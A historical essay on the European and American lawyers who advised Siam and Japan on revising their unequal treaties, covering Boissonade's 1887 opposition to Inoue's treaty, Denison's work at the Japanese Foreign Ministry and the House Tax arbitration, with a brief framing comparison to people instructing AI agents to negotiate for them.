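# Foreign Legal Advisers Who Negotiated for Siam and Japan, and Whether AI Agents Could Do the Same for People

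## Why Siam and Japan hired foreign lawyers

Between the 1870s and the 1930s, the governments of Siam (now Thailand) and Japan employed European and American lawyers to draft their laws and argue with the Western powers. The governments' main aim was to revise the treaties both countries had signed in the 1850s, later known as the unequal treaties. These fixed import duties at low rates and gave foreigners extraterritoriality, which meant they answered to their own consuls and law rather than to local courts. Siam and Japan received no equal rights in return. Japan regained the last of its lost rights in 1911, and Siam in 1937.

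The advisers knew more Western law than the ministers who paid them, and they came from the same legal world as the officials they negotiated with. People who instruct an AI agent to bargain for them with other AI systems may be in a similar position to the ministers, and the old cases offer a way to think about it.

### What the treaties took away

Siam's treaty came first. In 1855 Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, went to Bangkok with instructions to obtain jurisdiction over British subjects there (Koompirochana, 1972, *Siam in British Foreign Policy 1855-1938*). Under the resulting Bowring Treaty, no Siamese court could try a British subject, and Siam promised never to charge more than three per cent on British imports. Other Western states signed treaties on the same model up to 1870.

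Neither term seemed burdensome at the time. Numnonda, in *The First American Advisers in Thai History*, points out that nobody in the Siamese courts then knew anything of Western justice, and that a three per cent duty covered the state's simple needs. The terms became a burden later, when Western powers took control of the countries around Siam and Asians who claimed their protection became protégés, as exempt from Siamese courts as European merchants were. The government also needed money to modernise, but it could not raise its customs duties.

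Japan's turn came in 1858. On 29 July the American consul-general, Townsend Harris, signed a treaty at Edo (now Tokyo) that set the pattern for the British, French, Dutch and Russian treaties of the same year. Its sixth article, in 

 that "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* reproduces, sent Americans who committed offences against Japanese to American consular courts, for punishment under American law. Japanese who committed offences against Americans stayed under Japanese authorities. An annexed tariff fixed the duties. Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues (1999), in *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties*, give the rates: 5 per cent on a list of favoured imports, 35 per cent on liquor and 20 per cent on most other goods. In 1866 the Western envoys had these replaced with a uniform 5 per cent. The treaty had no end date. Either government could ask for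 revision after 4 July 1872, on a year's notice, but commissioners from both sides had to agree on the changes.

### How one refusal could stop everyone

The most-favoured-nation clause, a promise to give one treaty partner whatever the country gives to any other, kept Japan from settling with one friendly government at a time. *The Most-Favored-Nation Treatment in Japan's Treaty Practice during the Period 1854–1905* (1976) quotes Article 23 of Britain's 1858 treaty, which entitled British subjects to "free and equal participation in all privileges, immunities, and advantages" that Japan granted to any other nation, then or later, while Japan had no matching right.

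In 1878 the United States, which was friendly to Japan, signed a convention recognising Japan's exclusive right to set its own customs duties. In return, Japan agreed to open two more ports. But under Article X, in the Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty between Japan and the United States*, the convention would take effect only when Japan had concluded similar agreements with all the other treaty powers and those agreements had come into force. Any one of those powers could therefore block the American concession by declining to sign, and the convention never took effect.

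Dropping Article X would not have solved the problem. Britain could have claimed the two new ports for its own merchants under Article 23 and kept its 5 per cent tariff. According to Cortazzi and colleagues, the other powers gave notice that they would claim whatever the Americans received and would not concede jurisdiction over foreigners.

Japan needed someone who knew the Western legal authorities to argue over how to read the most-favored-nation clause. In 1888 it granted Mexicans the right to live and trade anywhere in the country, in return for what Mexico had promised in the same treaty. Britain claimed the same right for its subjects the next year, and France also sent a note. The foreign minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, held that foreigners could live and trade in the interior only if they accepted Japanese courts. He supported this reading with European treatises and an opinion by Hermann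 Roesler, a German jurist in Japanese service.

### Codes and courts first

Western governments defended consular courts by pointing to defects in local law. The argument had some basis, since Japanese officials in the 1850s commonly tortured suspects and the country had no properly promulgated criminal or civil code. But it also implied that consular courts would no longer be justified once Japan or Siam had laws and judges that Europeans could trust. Both governments therefore began writing codes.

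A legal code had to satisfy officials in London or Paris, who would compare it with their own law, and a lawyer trained in that law could tell beforehand what they would object to. He could also read the authoritative text of a treaty. The Dutch version of Harris's treaty was treated as the original, and a later convention between France and Siam, printed in the Directory and Chronicle (1926), provided that in any dispute over its meaning "the French text alone shall stand".

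Legal reform took away the best argument for refusing a treaty, but whether each power signed still depended on what it wanted. The foreign merchants in Japan's ports, most of them British, kept finding new objections. The *Japan Gazette* complained in 1881 that the new legal system followed continental Europe and had no juries. In 1892 a former Yokohama lawyer told a congress in London that Japan could not really count as a modern state until it gave up the Japanese language. The Foreign Office paid these critics less and less attention, and it neither consulted nor informed them in the talks that led to the treaty of 1894. By then it had other reasons to settle. Cortazzi and colleagues mention the wish to trade in the Japanese interior, the growing disunity of the powers and the pressure of Japanese politics.

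Siam's reforms took much longer. Its codes were not all in force until 1935, and it then opened the talks that ended the last foreign privileges.

### The work

Siam created the post of General Adviser in 1892 so that it could consult a senior foreigner on foreign relations, laws and administration. The first holder, the Belgian jurist Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, described his functions as purely consultative, without "any particle of executive power", though he could offer advice unasked. Edward Strobel, a Harvard law professor who took the post in 1903, described the job more fully in a letter that Numnonda quotes. He divided the work into foreign relations, legislation and opinions. He had taken charge of treaty negotiations with France, and he went to the Foreign Office every afternoon to see that letters received prompt answers. He showed draft laws on companies, harbours and hackney carriages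 to the foreign envoys before enactment. Ministers sent him questions daily, and the King had asked him whether Siam should take a foreign loan.

Much of a negotiation was conducted in writing. The US State Department's *Treaty and protocol between the United States and Siam, December 16, 1920* (1920) lists six notes between the department and the Siamese minister in Washington from 6 March to 3 June 1920. Each proposal brought a counter-proposal, and someone on the Siamese side had to work out what Siam would give up by accepting a changed phrase.

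Some advisers also argued in person. Jens Westengard, Strobel's successor, visited the American secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, and told him that Germany would follow if the United States agreed to a new treaty (Oblas, 1971). He was trying to reverse the most-favoured-nation problem by using one power's consent to win the next.

Lawyers made up a small part of the foreigners on the Siamese payroll. A British count of 1907 lists 126 Britons, 36 Germans, 12 Italians and 4 Americans, among other nationalities. The British worked in finance, customs, surveying and the railways, and the Italians worked mostly as architects and engineers. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, thought his country lacked trained people more than anything else, and he had no time to wait for a new generation of them to grow up. He wrote that employing foreigners was "like having ready-made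 textbooks".

### The results in outline

| Year | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | Japan | Britain signs a treaty to end its consular courts |
| 1899 | Japan | The revised treaties take effect, and foreigners come under Japanese courts |
| 1907 | Siam | France gives up part of its jurisdiction over Asian protégés, and Siam cedes territory |
| 1909 | Siam | Britain gives up most of its jurisdiction, and Siam cedes four Malay states |
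| 1911 | Japan | Japan regains full control of its customs duties |
| 1920 | Siam | The United States gives up its consular courts, subject to a temporary safeguard |
| 1925 | Siam | Britain agrees to a definite time for full Siamese control of courts and duties |
| 1937 | Siam | Britain gives up the last remnants of its jurisdiction |

The most-favoured-nation clause was again the reason Japan waited twelve years between regaining control of its courts and regaining control of its customs. Britain, France and Germany had kept fixed rates on a total of 59 items, and the clause extended those rates to every other treaty power. *The Most-Favored-Nation Treatment in Japan's Treaty Practice during the Period 1854–1905* also records that Japan obtained consular jurisdiction in Siam in 1898, a year before its own release from consular courts.

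### Judging a hired expert

A minister who hires a lawyer because nobody in his own service knows Western law will have trouble checking that lawyer's work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The agent acts for the principal, usually knows more than the principal does, and may have different goals.

Treaty work was especially hard to check. The three per cent duty had looked harmless in 1855, and its damage took decades to show. Success or failure also revealed little about the adviser, since Britain might reject even an excellent draft for reasons of its own. Chulalongkorn relied on credentials and spoke of hiring men "whose qualifications have already been proven and guaranteed". A chair at Harvard was good evidence of a professor's learning, but little evidence of whose side he would take.

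The Siamese knew this, and according to Oblas (1972), they turned to an American because they could not find an adviser in Europe who was both loyal and capable. They had already reasoned that a British adviser would worry France and a French one would worry Britain, so they looked for nationals of countries with no designs on Siam. They also kept contracts short, at one or two years in the cases Numnonda describes, which gave them regular chances to let an adviser go if he disappointed them.

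Choosing advisers by nationality guarded against loyalty to a rival government, but an adviser could also have private interests. J. F. Lowder, a legal adviser to the Japanese government, had hoped for a judgeship under 1887 proposals to put foreign judges on the Japanese bench. When he learned that Japan meant to abandon all such safeguards, he wrote to the London *Times*, and in September 1890 he helped organise a large protest meeting in Yokohama against his employer's policy.

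Lowder at least dissented in public. Strobel preferred to settle questions unofficially, on friendly terms with the foreign envoys, and by his own account this cleared a backlog of disputes. But his employers could not easily follow much of this bargaining. According to a British report of 1907, Strobel had "the whole conduct of foreign affairs" in his hands. That was far more power than the consultative post Rolin-Jaequemyns had described, though a British diplomat may have overrated the one official he found it easy to deal with. Numnonda, who thinks highly of the American advisers, calls them mainly impartial mediators between Siam and the two European powers. Siam may well have gained from mediation, but it was paying for an adviser of its own, and a mediator has obligations to both sides.

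## Boissonade: the adviser who opposed his own minister's treaty, 1887

On 1 June 1887 Gustave Boissonade, a French jurist who had worked for the Japanese government since 1873, wrote an opinion against a treaty the foreign minister was about to sign. The treaty would have abolished consular courts in Japan, and Boissonade had spent most of his time there drafting codes for that purpose. By September the government had put off the talks indefinitely and the minister had resigned.

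### From Paris to Tokyo

Japan's first justice minister, Etō Shinpei, wanted to model Japanese law on the French codes. He hired one French lawyer, Georges Bousquet, in 1872 and asked for more. The French envoy in Tokyo, Paul de Turenne, reported home that France could display its influence over Japan through law, as it could through military training.

Iwatani (岩谷, 2026), in *ボワソナード・ウィグモア・慶應*, a lecture on Boissonade and the American jurist John Henry Wigmore, describes how Japan recruited Boissonade. He was qualified to teach at the Paris law faculty but had just missed a chair there. By some accounts he still hesitated to go. Japan offered him 3,745 francs a month, more than five times the pay of a Paris teacher of his rank, and only the head of the Japanese government earned more. His contract ran for three years at a time and limited him to "assisting and advising" on laws and regulations.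 He landed on 15 November 1873, a month after Etō had left the government in a political quarrel, and stayed for 22 years.

Ministers also consulted him on foreign affairs. In 1874 he was prominent in the negotiations with China that followed Japan's military expedition to Taiwan, and in 1882 the government asked him how to settle a violent crisis in Korea. It had already awarded him the Order of the Rising Sun, second class, in 1876. The Japanese embassy in France writes in *Gustave BOISSONADE, le père du droit moderne japonais* that he was the first foreigner to receive it.

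### The codes

In 1874, in his first lecture at the Ministry of Justice's law school, Boissonade argued that Japan could use French law as a guide. Many Japanese doubted that their country could learn much from the law of a nation with such a different history. Boissonade replied that a natural law existed before any written code, that this law was reason itself, and that reason governed all people alike. He said that Western law, and French law above all, rested on this natural law.

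Boissonade worked on the penal code from 1875 and the code of criminal procedure from 1877. The government promulgated both in 1880, and they took effect in 1882. The civil code took him most of the 1880s. According to *『プロジェ初版』について* (大久保, 七戸, 1999), he wrote in French, and Japanese commissioners translated his text, debated the translation and settled a version for the cabinet. The cabinet sent it to the Genrōin, a legislative chamber, and then to the Privy Council, before the Emperor approved it. The Japanese therefore had several chances to correct his drafts.

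The government promulgated the civil code in 1890, but two years later the new parliament, the Imperial Diet, postponed it, and it never took effect. Critics said that a foreigner's code could not fit Japanese customs and would ruin family morals. Lawyers trained in English law were also fighting those trained in French law. Iwatani points out that the charge about the family was largely unfair, because Japanese jurists had drafted the family provisions and had put much of the traditional household system into them.

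The complaint about custom had more substance. The Ministry of Justice had surveyed local customs around the country to help draft the code, and Boissonade admitted to Wigmore in an 1891 letter that he had never used the survey. Wigmore was then teaching Anglo-American law at Keio, a private college in Tokyo. He studied the same material and concluded, in a series of unsigned newspaper articles, that the code did not conflict with existing custom. The articles began to appear in October 1892, five months after the Diet voted to postpone the code.

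### The Egyptian model

Foreign governments were unlikely to hand their citizens over to Japanese judges without a safeguard. One model was Egypt's mixed courts, where foreign judges sat with local ones in cases that involved foreigners. *Consular Courts and Japan during the Early Meiji Era* (Fukushima, 1980) traces Japanese interest in these courts to 1873, when the Egyptian foreign minister, Nubar Pasha, advised a member of the Iwakura Mission, a Japanese embassy then touring the West. A Japanese translation of the Egyptian rules followed in 1874. Japanese jurists also asked Boissonade to lecture on the history of consular jurisdiction and on Islamic law, so he knew the background long before the proposal reached Japan.

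Another Frenchman in Japanese service, Albert Charles Du Bousquet, suggested something similar in July 1874. Under his plan Japanese courts would take over cases from the consuls, but the judges and jurors in cases against foreigners would include foreigners approved by their envoys or consuls. Japan would also get the envoys' agreement beforehand to its rules on petty offences and on trade between Japanese and foreigners. Iokibe (五百旗頭), in *条約の運用と改正の間*, thinks Japan could not have recovered its jurisdiction at the time with much smaller concessions, but doubts that the government would have accepted the plan, because it required consulting the envoys.

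Japanese officials had already dealt with this for years. In practice, foreigners obeyed only the rules their envoys had approved, although the treaties did not require Japan to seek that approval. Negotiations over rules on hunting with guns were unpleasant and lasted years, and several people were injured in the meantime. Harbour rules met the same resistance. In 1879, during a cholera epidemic, the German ship *Hesperia* ignored Japanese quarantine officers, entered Yokohama and landed its passengers. Iokibe, in *国士官僚の明暗*, argues that for much of this period the government cared more about recovering its everyday power to regulate than about abolishing consular courts.

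### What Inoue Kaoru agreed to

According to *明治前半期における井上馨の東亜外交政略* (Yasuoka 安岡, 1965), Inoue Kaoru ran the foreign ministry from September 1879 to September 1887, the longest tenure of any Meiji foreign minister. At a preliminary conference with the treaty powers in Tokyo in 1882, he began with modest demands for regulatory powers and higher tariffs, and the talks stalled. On 5 April he offered to open the interior of Japan to foreigners in the future and asked the powers to negotiate on jurisdiction as well. They welcomed the offer.

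The full conference opened in 1886 at the Foreign Ministry. Inoue took the chair, although he knew no French and had trouble following rapid English. He submitted a draft in May, and Britain and Germany then put forward their own, as the outline of Tsuruoka (靏岡, 2016), *井上期条約改正交渉と知的財産権（下）*, shows. Fukushima attributes the demand for foreign judges to this Anglo-German draft, and says Britain had decided on a mixed court for Japan like Egypt's. By April 1887 Inoue and the foreign delegates had agreed on a treaty of jurisdiction. Its main terms were these:

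- **Consular courts.** The powers would give them up, and foreigners would come under Japanese courts.
- **The interior.** Japan would open the whole country. Until then foreigners could live and trade only in the open ports and cities and walk in a limited area around them. Anyone going further needed special permission.
- **Foreign judges.** Japan would appoint foreign judges and prosecutors to its own courts for cases involving foreigners.
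- **The codes.** Japan would complete its legal codes and notify foreign governments of them in advance.

Iwatani describes the last clause as advance inspection, in which the powers would check whether each code was civilised enough. Iokibe reads it more mildly, as a way for foreign governments to satisfy themselves that the main codes followed Western principles, which was different from haggling over every harbour rule. Inoue even found the clause useful during the conference. When several envoys wanted to redesign the Japanese judiciary in detail, he could answer that their own governments would review the law on the courts and that the envoys should not pre-empt them.

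Iokibe considers the agreement an excellent result for 1887. Inoue had got the powers, as a group, to concede the most important principle. They could have used the most-favoured-nation clause against any separate deal.

### Boissonade's objections

Boissonade was not supposed to know what was in the secret draft, but he found out. On 10 May he discussed it with Inoue Kowashi, a senior government lawyer who shared the foreign minister's surname but opposed his treaty. The two men had clashed some years earlier over whether the code of criminal procedure should provide for juries, a dispute Kirby covers in *Robert Beadon and the Japanese Jury System Debate of 1878–1880*.

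Boissonade's written opinion followed on 1 June. He first questioned whether foreign judges would be impartial. Fukushima reports that he also made a broader constitutional argument that an independent state which appointed foreign judges would lose its judicial independence, and then its national independence. Boissonade then argued that if foreign governments examined Japan's legal codes before they took effect, they would infringe its power to legislate and interfere in its internal affairs.

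The argument about impartiality had an obvious weakness, because the existing consular courts were worse. In 1873 the British merchant Thomas Blakiston beat a Japanese servant whom he suspected of theft and locked him in a storehouse, where the servant hanged himself. The acting British consul at Hakodate fined Blakiston 400 dollars for the beating, but accepted his defence that the Japanese police had neglected their work and left him to question the man himself. A foreign judge paid by Japan might also have favoured a foreign defendant, but he would at least have sat in a Japanese court. By rejecting the treaty, Japan kept the consular courts until 1899.

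The constitutional argument is harder to answer. Consular courts were an exception to Japanese sovereignty, imposed under pressure, and everyone knew that Japan wanted to end them. Foreign judges would have become part of the Japanese state with its consent. Siam later accepted foreign judges and remained independent, so Boissonade was wrong to think Japan would necessarily lose its independence. But he was right that Japan would be exchanging one foreign privilege for another, and it could not know how long the new one would last.

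Iokibe is right to distinguish notification about the codes from prior consultation, but the difference did little to reassure officials who had spent years asking envoys to approve hunting rules. They saw the clause as extending the same humiliation to the civil code.

### The leak and the end of the talks

Boissonade wrote his opinion for the government, but secretly printed copies soon circulated. One surviving pamphlet, catalogued by the University of Tokyo as *谷干城氏意見書, 板垣退助氏意見書, 勝安房氏口演覚書、ボアソナード意見書?, 憲法議案ヲ下附セラレンコトヲ奏請スルノ意見書、元老院章程ニ関スル意見書*, contains papers by the agriculture and commerce minister Tani Kanjō, the opposition leader Itagaki Taisuke and the elder statesman Katsu Awa, along with a text that the cataloguers tentatively attribute to Boissonade. Readers of such a collection would have seen him as one of several critics, alongside some of the best-known men in Japan.

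The papers offended national pride, and the government began to fear serious unrest. It withdrew the draft and told the foreign envoys that it was postponing the conference indefinitely. According to Fukushima, the government meant to resume the conference only when the codes were finished. Inoue Kaoru took responsibility and resigned.

### Whom he was serving

Inoue Kaoru, the minister responsible for foreign affairs, had reason to feel betrayed. He had spent years on the treaty, and Boissonade, a salaried foreign adviser, had obtained a confidential draft and taken his objections to one of Inoue's opponents. If every adviser did this, no minister could negotiate safely. Boissonade also had a personal stake, because the notification clause would have sent his own civil code to London and Berlin for examination, which he is unlikely to have welcomed.

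But his contract was with the Japanese government, which was divided in 1887. Tani sat in the same cabinet as Inoue and wrote against the treaty. Boissonade could not have agreed with both of them, and an adviser who kept quiet about a danger to the state to please one minister would have been of little use to it. He put his case in a private conversation with an official and then in a paper to the government. Iwatani blames no one by name for the leak. Boissonade also argued against creating the judgeships for foreigners, one of which Lowder had hoped to get.

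The best evidence of his loyalty is how the French legation reacted. The French minister, Adam Sienkiewicz, summoned Boissonade and complained that he had caused "some difficulty" for him. The Italian minister, Renato de Martino, who was present, defended Boissonade, saying he had only done what was natural. This account comes from Boissonade himself, in the record of his conversation with Inoue Kowashi on 10 May, and he may have embellished it. Three weeks later he put his objections in writing, although he had already angered his own country's representative. France had hoped to gain influence through its lawyers in Japan, but in this dispute one of them took the Japanese side against French policy.

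On balance, Boissonade was loyal to the state but disloyal to his minister. His defence is weakest on how he learned of the draft, which he had no right to see. The government could have avoided the problem by consulting him openly before April, as it had over China and Korea.

### Whether the memorandum decided the outcome

Historians who give Boissonade much of the credit can point to the timing. The delegates agreed on the draft in April, and he was objecting by May. Iokibe writes that his criticism of the notification clause set off the strong opposition inside the government. Iwatani links the secret printing of his opinion directly to the fear of unrest that made ministers give way. The Foreign Ministry took him seriously enough to prepare a rebuttal. It appears in JACAR's *Treaties Revision Problem during Minister of Foreign Affairs Inoue's Ministership Part 6*, the catalogue entry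 for a file of documents copied for Inoue's biographers.

The same file also lists Tani's opinion, a rebuttal of it, and a paper on jurisdiction by the justice minister, Yamada Akiyoshi. Boissonade was one of several people the Foreign Ministry had to answer. Fukushima says a movement against treaty revision had already spread across Japan when Boissonade's opinion became known, and then grew more violent. Critics inside and outside the government had long thought Inoue too eager to please foreigners, and they treated the Rokumeikan, the Tokyo hall where he entertained Western guests, as a symbol of this. Iokibe adds that Inoue Kowashi campaigned openly against the draft, and that Arishima Takeshi of the Finance Ministry complained that the foreign minister was not defending his ministry's powers.

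Boissonade probably did not cause the treaty's defeat, but he made it quicker and more likely. Officials like Inoue Kowashi had the motive and the position to fight the treaty, and the popular movement made it dangerous to sign. Boissonade gave their case authority. Inoue Kaoru could accuse his Japanese critics of failing to understand what Western governments required, but he could hardly say that of a Paris jurist who had written Japan's penal code. Boissonade's warning also impressed the public because, as a foreigner, he seemed to have nothing to gain from it. But five years later, opponents of the civil code he had drafted cited his French nationality as a reason to reject it.

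Britain gave up its demand for foreign judges only when it saw a political risk in keeping it, not because of legal argument. According to Ōishi (大石) in *大隈条約改正交渉再考*, Ōkuma Shigenobu, the next foreign minister to attempt a full revision, first left both the judges and the delivery of the codes out of his plan, but his draft ended up close to the 1887 framework. Ōishi explains in *青木外相期の条約改正交渉* that the British later feared Germany and others would take advantage of a weak, divided government in Tokyo, and that calls in the first Diet to scrap the treaties altogether would push that government into something rash. They decided to make an early counter-proposal without the judges, and four years after that Diet opened they signed the treaty that ended their consular courts.

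## Denison and Siebold inside Japanese diplomacy, 1880–1914

Henry Willard Denison, an American lawyer, advised the Japanese Foreign Ministry from May 1880 until his death in July 1914. His tenure covered Inoue Kaoru's failed conference, the 1894 treaty that ended British consular courts, and the wars with China and Russia. The ministry issued most of his writing under its own name, so his share in the results is harder to establish than Boissonade's. The role of Alexander von Siebold, a German in Japanese service during the same years, is even harder to establish.

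### From the consular court to the Foreign Ministry

Denison came to Japan with none of Boissonade's standing. According to the Portsmouth Peace Treaty website's *Henry Willard Denison, Son of Lancaster*, he began as a printer's apprentice on a New Hampshire newspaper, and a relative in the War Department found him a government post in Washington. He then became a customs clerk and studied law. He earned a law degree according to the website, but according to another account he left for Japan before he finished. In 1869 he went to Yokohama as American vice-consul.

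His main duty there was to prosecute cases in the consular court, so for several years he earned his living from extraterritoriality and learned how it worked in practice.

In July 1875 Denison wrote to John Bingham, the American minister to Japan, asking for help finding a post with the Japanese government, preferably in finance or foreign affairs. His consular contract ran out in 1876, and on Bingham's advice he stayed in Yokohama and practised law. In 1880 Bingham recommended him to the Foreign Ministry, which hired him.

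The ministry was taking a risk, since a diplomat of one of the treaty powers had chosen its legal adviser. But the United States had already agreed in principle to give Japan back control of its tariff, and Denison had worked in Yokohama for more than ten years. Japanese officials knew him as a capable lawyer and did not have to rely on a professor's reputation in Paris.

### Opinions and drafts

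The ministry first asked Denison to explain *Elements of International Law*, a textbook by the American jurist Henry Wheaton that officials across East Asia relied on. Japan had the book but needed someone to tell a minister how a Western foreign office would understand a passage in it. Denison later wrote legal opinions and put Japanese positions into English for diplomatic notes and treaties.

Historians have trouble assigning credit for this sort of work. In 1879 the Japanese government asked Robert Beadon, an English barrister who later served at the Foreign Ministry in 1881 and 1882, whether Japan should adopt juries, and he advised against it in the short term. Japanese scholars think his opinion was crucial in turning senior officials against the idea, but from the 1920s they attributed it to a British adviser called Robert Breider. Kirby finds no evidence that the government employed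 anyone of that name. If such an important paper could be credited to the wrong person for decades, much of Denison's routine drafting can probably never be traced to him.

Denison's first years at the ministry went well for Japan. Cortazzi and colleagues describe a series of successful Japanese attacks on extraterritoriality by the early 1880s. The Foreign Office in London accepted Japan's reading of the treaties on crucial points, and its envoy in Tokyo, Sir Harry Parkes, had to retreat. Denison may well have helped with the arguments, but Japanese officials had been contesting these points before he arrived, and the timing alone does not show that Japan succeeded because of him.

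Denison later worked closely on treaty revision with Ōkuma Shigenobu and with Mutsu Munemitsu, who became foreign minister in 1892. By then Japan was asking for much more. Its negotiators had dropped the foreign judges from their proposals by 1890, arguing that a country with Western-style codes and a parliament could not be expected to accept them. Denison could help phrase that argument, but it depended on the legal and political reforms Japanese governments had made in the meantime.

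### The treaty of 1894

Mutsu directed the negotiations from Tokyo, and Aoki Shūzō conducted them in London. Both had diplomatic experience. Mutsu had signed Japan's treaty with Mexico, according to an outline of his career by JACAR, the Japanese archive of Asian historical records. Aoki had joined the Foreign Ministry in 1873, served as minister to Germany and been foreign minister in two cabinets (National Diet Library, *AOKI Shuzo*). Aoki and the British foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, signed the treaty with Britain on 16 July 1894.

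Article 20 of the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* (full text in "The World and Japan" Database) ended the jurisdiction of British courts in Japan from the day the treaty took effect and gave it to Japanese courts. The treaty made no provision for foreign judges or for sending Japan's legal codes abroad. In return, British subjects could live, travel and trade anywhere in Japan. They could own houses, factories and shops, but only lease the land. The foreign settlements in the ports would become part of the surrounding Japanese towns.

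This time the most-favoured-nation clause bound both sides, but the treaty was not fully equal. It excluded India, Canada, the Australian colonies and several other British possessions unless Britain gave notice within two years that they wished to join. British ships could also keep carrying cargo between most of Japan's open ports, a trade that states usually reserve for their own vessels.

Japan had to wait for the main benefits. A separate protocol set new import duties that were to apply almost immediately, but the treaty itself could not take effect for five years, and Japan had to give a year's notice before it did. It would then run for twelve years. Since it took effect in July 1899, Japan could not end it before July 1911, the year it regained full control of its customs.

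Mutsu and Aoki made the political choice to settle first with Britain, which had the largest trade with Japan and the most elaborate system of consular courts, instead of calling another joint conference. The United States signed in November 1894, Germany in April 1896 and France that August. Mutsu's government also accepted five more years of consular courts and a longer wait for the tariff to be rid of the foreign judges, a political exchange that no adviser had the authority to make.

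Who wrote the treaty's wording is much less certain. Both the British and American treaties were in English. The American treaty, as reproduced by GovInfo, the American government's publications service, opens with almost the same preamble as the British one, so the drafters evidently reused wording. Denison worked closely with Mutsu, and English drafting was his job, so he probably helped draft the Japanese proposals. But the British also supplied drafts, including one for the article on the foreign settlements, and the finished treaty doesn't show which phrases were Denison's.

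Siebold's part is even less clear. He was the son of Philipp Franz von Siebold, a physician who had taught Western medicine at Nagasaki, and he had interpreted for the British legation before joining the Japanese service. His German, English and Japanese would have been useful to Aoki, and histories of the treaty usually give him a supporting role in London. The treaty does not mention him. Aoki held full powers and signed the treaty, so he was responsible for its terms even where an assistant had suggested the wording.

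### The House Tax case

Article 18 of the treaty later led to a dispute in which Japan lost money and some prestige. Under the old treaties foreigners could not own land in Japan, so the government had leased them plots in the settlements in perpetuity for a fixed annual payment. The article confirmed these leases and provided that "no conditions whatsoever other than those contained in such existing leases" would apply to the property. After 1899 Japan wanted to tax the houses on the plots, but Britain, France and Germany objected.

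The British minister sent a note in February 1902, and the Japanese foreign minister proposed arbitration in his reply of 15 March, as the American minister in Tokyo reported to Washington (Buck, 1902, *Buck to Mr. Hay*). Komura Jutarō, by then foreign minister, acted for Japan in the arbitration protocol, which is in the treaty records of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1903). Three members of the Permanent Court of Arbitration at The Hague would decide the dispute. The European governments named Louis Renault, the legal adviser of the French foreign ministry, and Japan named Motono Ichirō, its minister in Paris. These two chose Gregers Gram, a Norwegian, as umpire.

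In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Japanese House Tax* (1905), Japan argued that the state owned the land while the tenants owned the buildings, so an exemption that came with the lease could cover only the land. The majority answered that the tenants had leased the plots to build on them, and that in some places they forfeited the lease if they did not. It held that ownership under civil law did not settle a question about tax.

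Japan also said that the houses had escaped tax only because the consular courts refused to enforce Japanese tax law. The majority found no proof of this and added that Japan did not even claim to have reserved its rights in any communication to the three governments. A formal reservation is a short document, and a legal adviser would naturally be the one to suggest it. Denison had been in the post since 1880, so he may bear some of the blame for the omission, though a minister may equally have ignored his advice.

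The negotiating record damaged Japan's case the most. Early proposals for the British treaty would have given foreign landholders ownership of their plots and made them pay the same taxes as Japanese subjects. The Japanese representative then suggested "maintenance of the status quo in the foreign settlements", and the British delegate drafted the article on that basis. Japan now argued that the phrase referred only to land, but nobody had said so at the time, and in practice neither land nor houses had been taxed.

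The text gave Japan's reading some support. The paragraph of Article 18 on leases refers only to "conditions", while the next paragraph, on land set aside for public purposes, expressly exempts that land from "all taxes and charges". This suggests that the drafters mentioned taxes when they meant them. But the paragraph on public land uses "lands" where the one on leases uses "property", and the majority thought the powers would have said land if they had meant only land. The French treaty was worse for Japan because it named taxes explicitly.

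On 22 May 1905 Renault and Gram decided that both the land and the buildings were exempt, including any buildings that leaseholders might add later. Motono recorded his complete disagreement, which an American diplomat noted was the first dissent under the Hague Convention of 1899 (Garrett, *Chargé Garrett to the Secretary of State*). The exemption lasted, and in 1937 a Japanese Foreign Ministry spokesman counted about 119 acres still under perpetual lease.

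According to the tribunal, a Japanese negotiator proposed the phrase "status quo" and a British negotiator turned it into an article. Japan badly needed an expert at that point to ask what the phrase included. The award does not name the Japanese negotiator or the lawyers who argued the case. Denison was reportedly one of Japan's members of the Permanent Court, along with Motono, but Japan did not choose him to sit on the tribunal. As the ministry's legal adviser he very probably worked on the written case, though there is no direct evidence of this.

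### The wars and Portsmouth

During the war with China in 1894 and 1895, Denison wrote legal opinions defending Japan's position and helped draft the peace treaty signed at Shimonoseki. Russia, Germany and France then made Japan return the Liaodong peninsula, which China had just ceded. Hardliners in the military blamed Denison for failing to foresee this. Mutsu and the prime minister, Itō Hirobumi, supported him.

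The criticism was mostly unfair. A legal adviser can be expected to know whether a cession is valid, but ministers and their envoys have to judge whether three powers will act together to undo it. The episode suggests that people in Tokyo thought Denison influential, though they may also have found it easier to blame a foreigner than the prime minister.

The Portsmouth Peace Treaty website's *People, Part Two* says that Denison also drafted the government's positions for the Anglo-Japanese Alliance of 1902, which gave Japan an ally before its war with Russia. This is plausible, since other accounts also say he helped Komura in those negotiations, but the website is not always reliable on details. Its longer biography of Denison dates the alliance to 1898, and its page on the delegates calls Kaneko Kentarō, one of Itō's assistants, the main author of the Meiji constitution. The biography draws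 on research in Denison's home town and on the historian John Curtis Perry, who held a professorship named after Denison.

Denison's work on the peace with Russia is easier to establish. In August 1905 he went with Komura to Portsmouth, New Hampshire, where the delegations negotiated for about a month. He and the Russian jurist Fyodor Martens then wrote the final text from the protocols, the records of what the two sides had agreed. The delegates signed it on 5 September.

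The drafting took skill, and each man could watch for phrases that favoured the other side. Japan had good reason to take care over the wording, since the House Tax award was less than four months old. But Denison was putting into treaty language a settlement that others had reached. Komura and the government in Tokyo had to decide whether to make peace without the indemnity Japan had demanded.

### Why ministers kept him for 34 years

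Foreign advisers usually had contracts of three or five years, but Denison stayed until he died. Each year he knew more about old notes and promises that younger officials had never seen. Because he stayed, he also had little reason to please anyone outside the ministry, whereas an adviser on a short contract, like those in Siam, had to think about his next employer.

Denison also stayed out of public argument. J. F. Lowder had organised a meeting against his own employer's policy, and Durham Stevens, another American adviser, defended Japanese policy in the press. Siebold published *Japan's accession to the comity of nations* (1901), a short book on how Japan had joined the states that treated one another as equals. Denison seems to have published nothing similar. This suited ministers, who could take the credit for successful negotiations, as Mutsu did in his memoir of the period.

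The government rewarded him generously, with a decoration and 10,000 yen in 1896 and another decoration and 15,000 yen in 1902, after the alliance with Britain. According to the Portsmouth Peace Treaty website, the court held back news of his death until the Emperor had awarded him the Order of the Chrysanthemum, the country's highest. He had a state funeral and was buried beside Komura. Hara Takashi, a future prime minister, commissioned a bronze bust of him, which now stands in the Foreign Ministry's training centre for diplomats.

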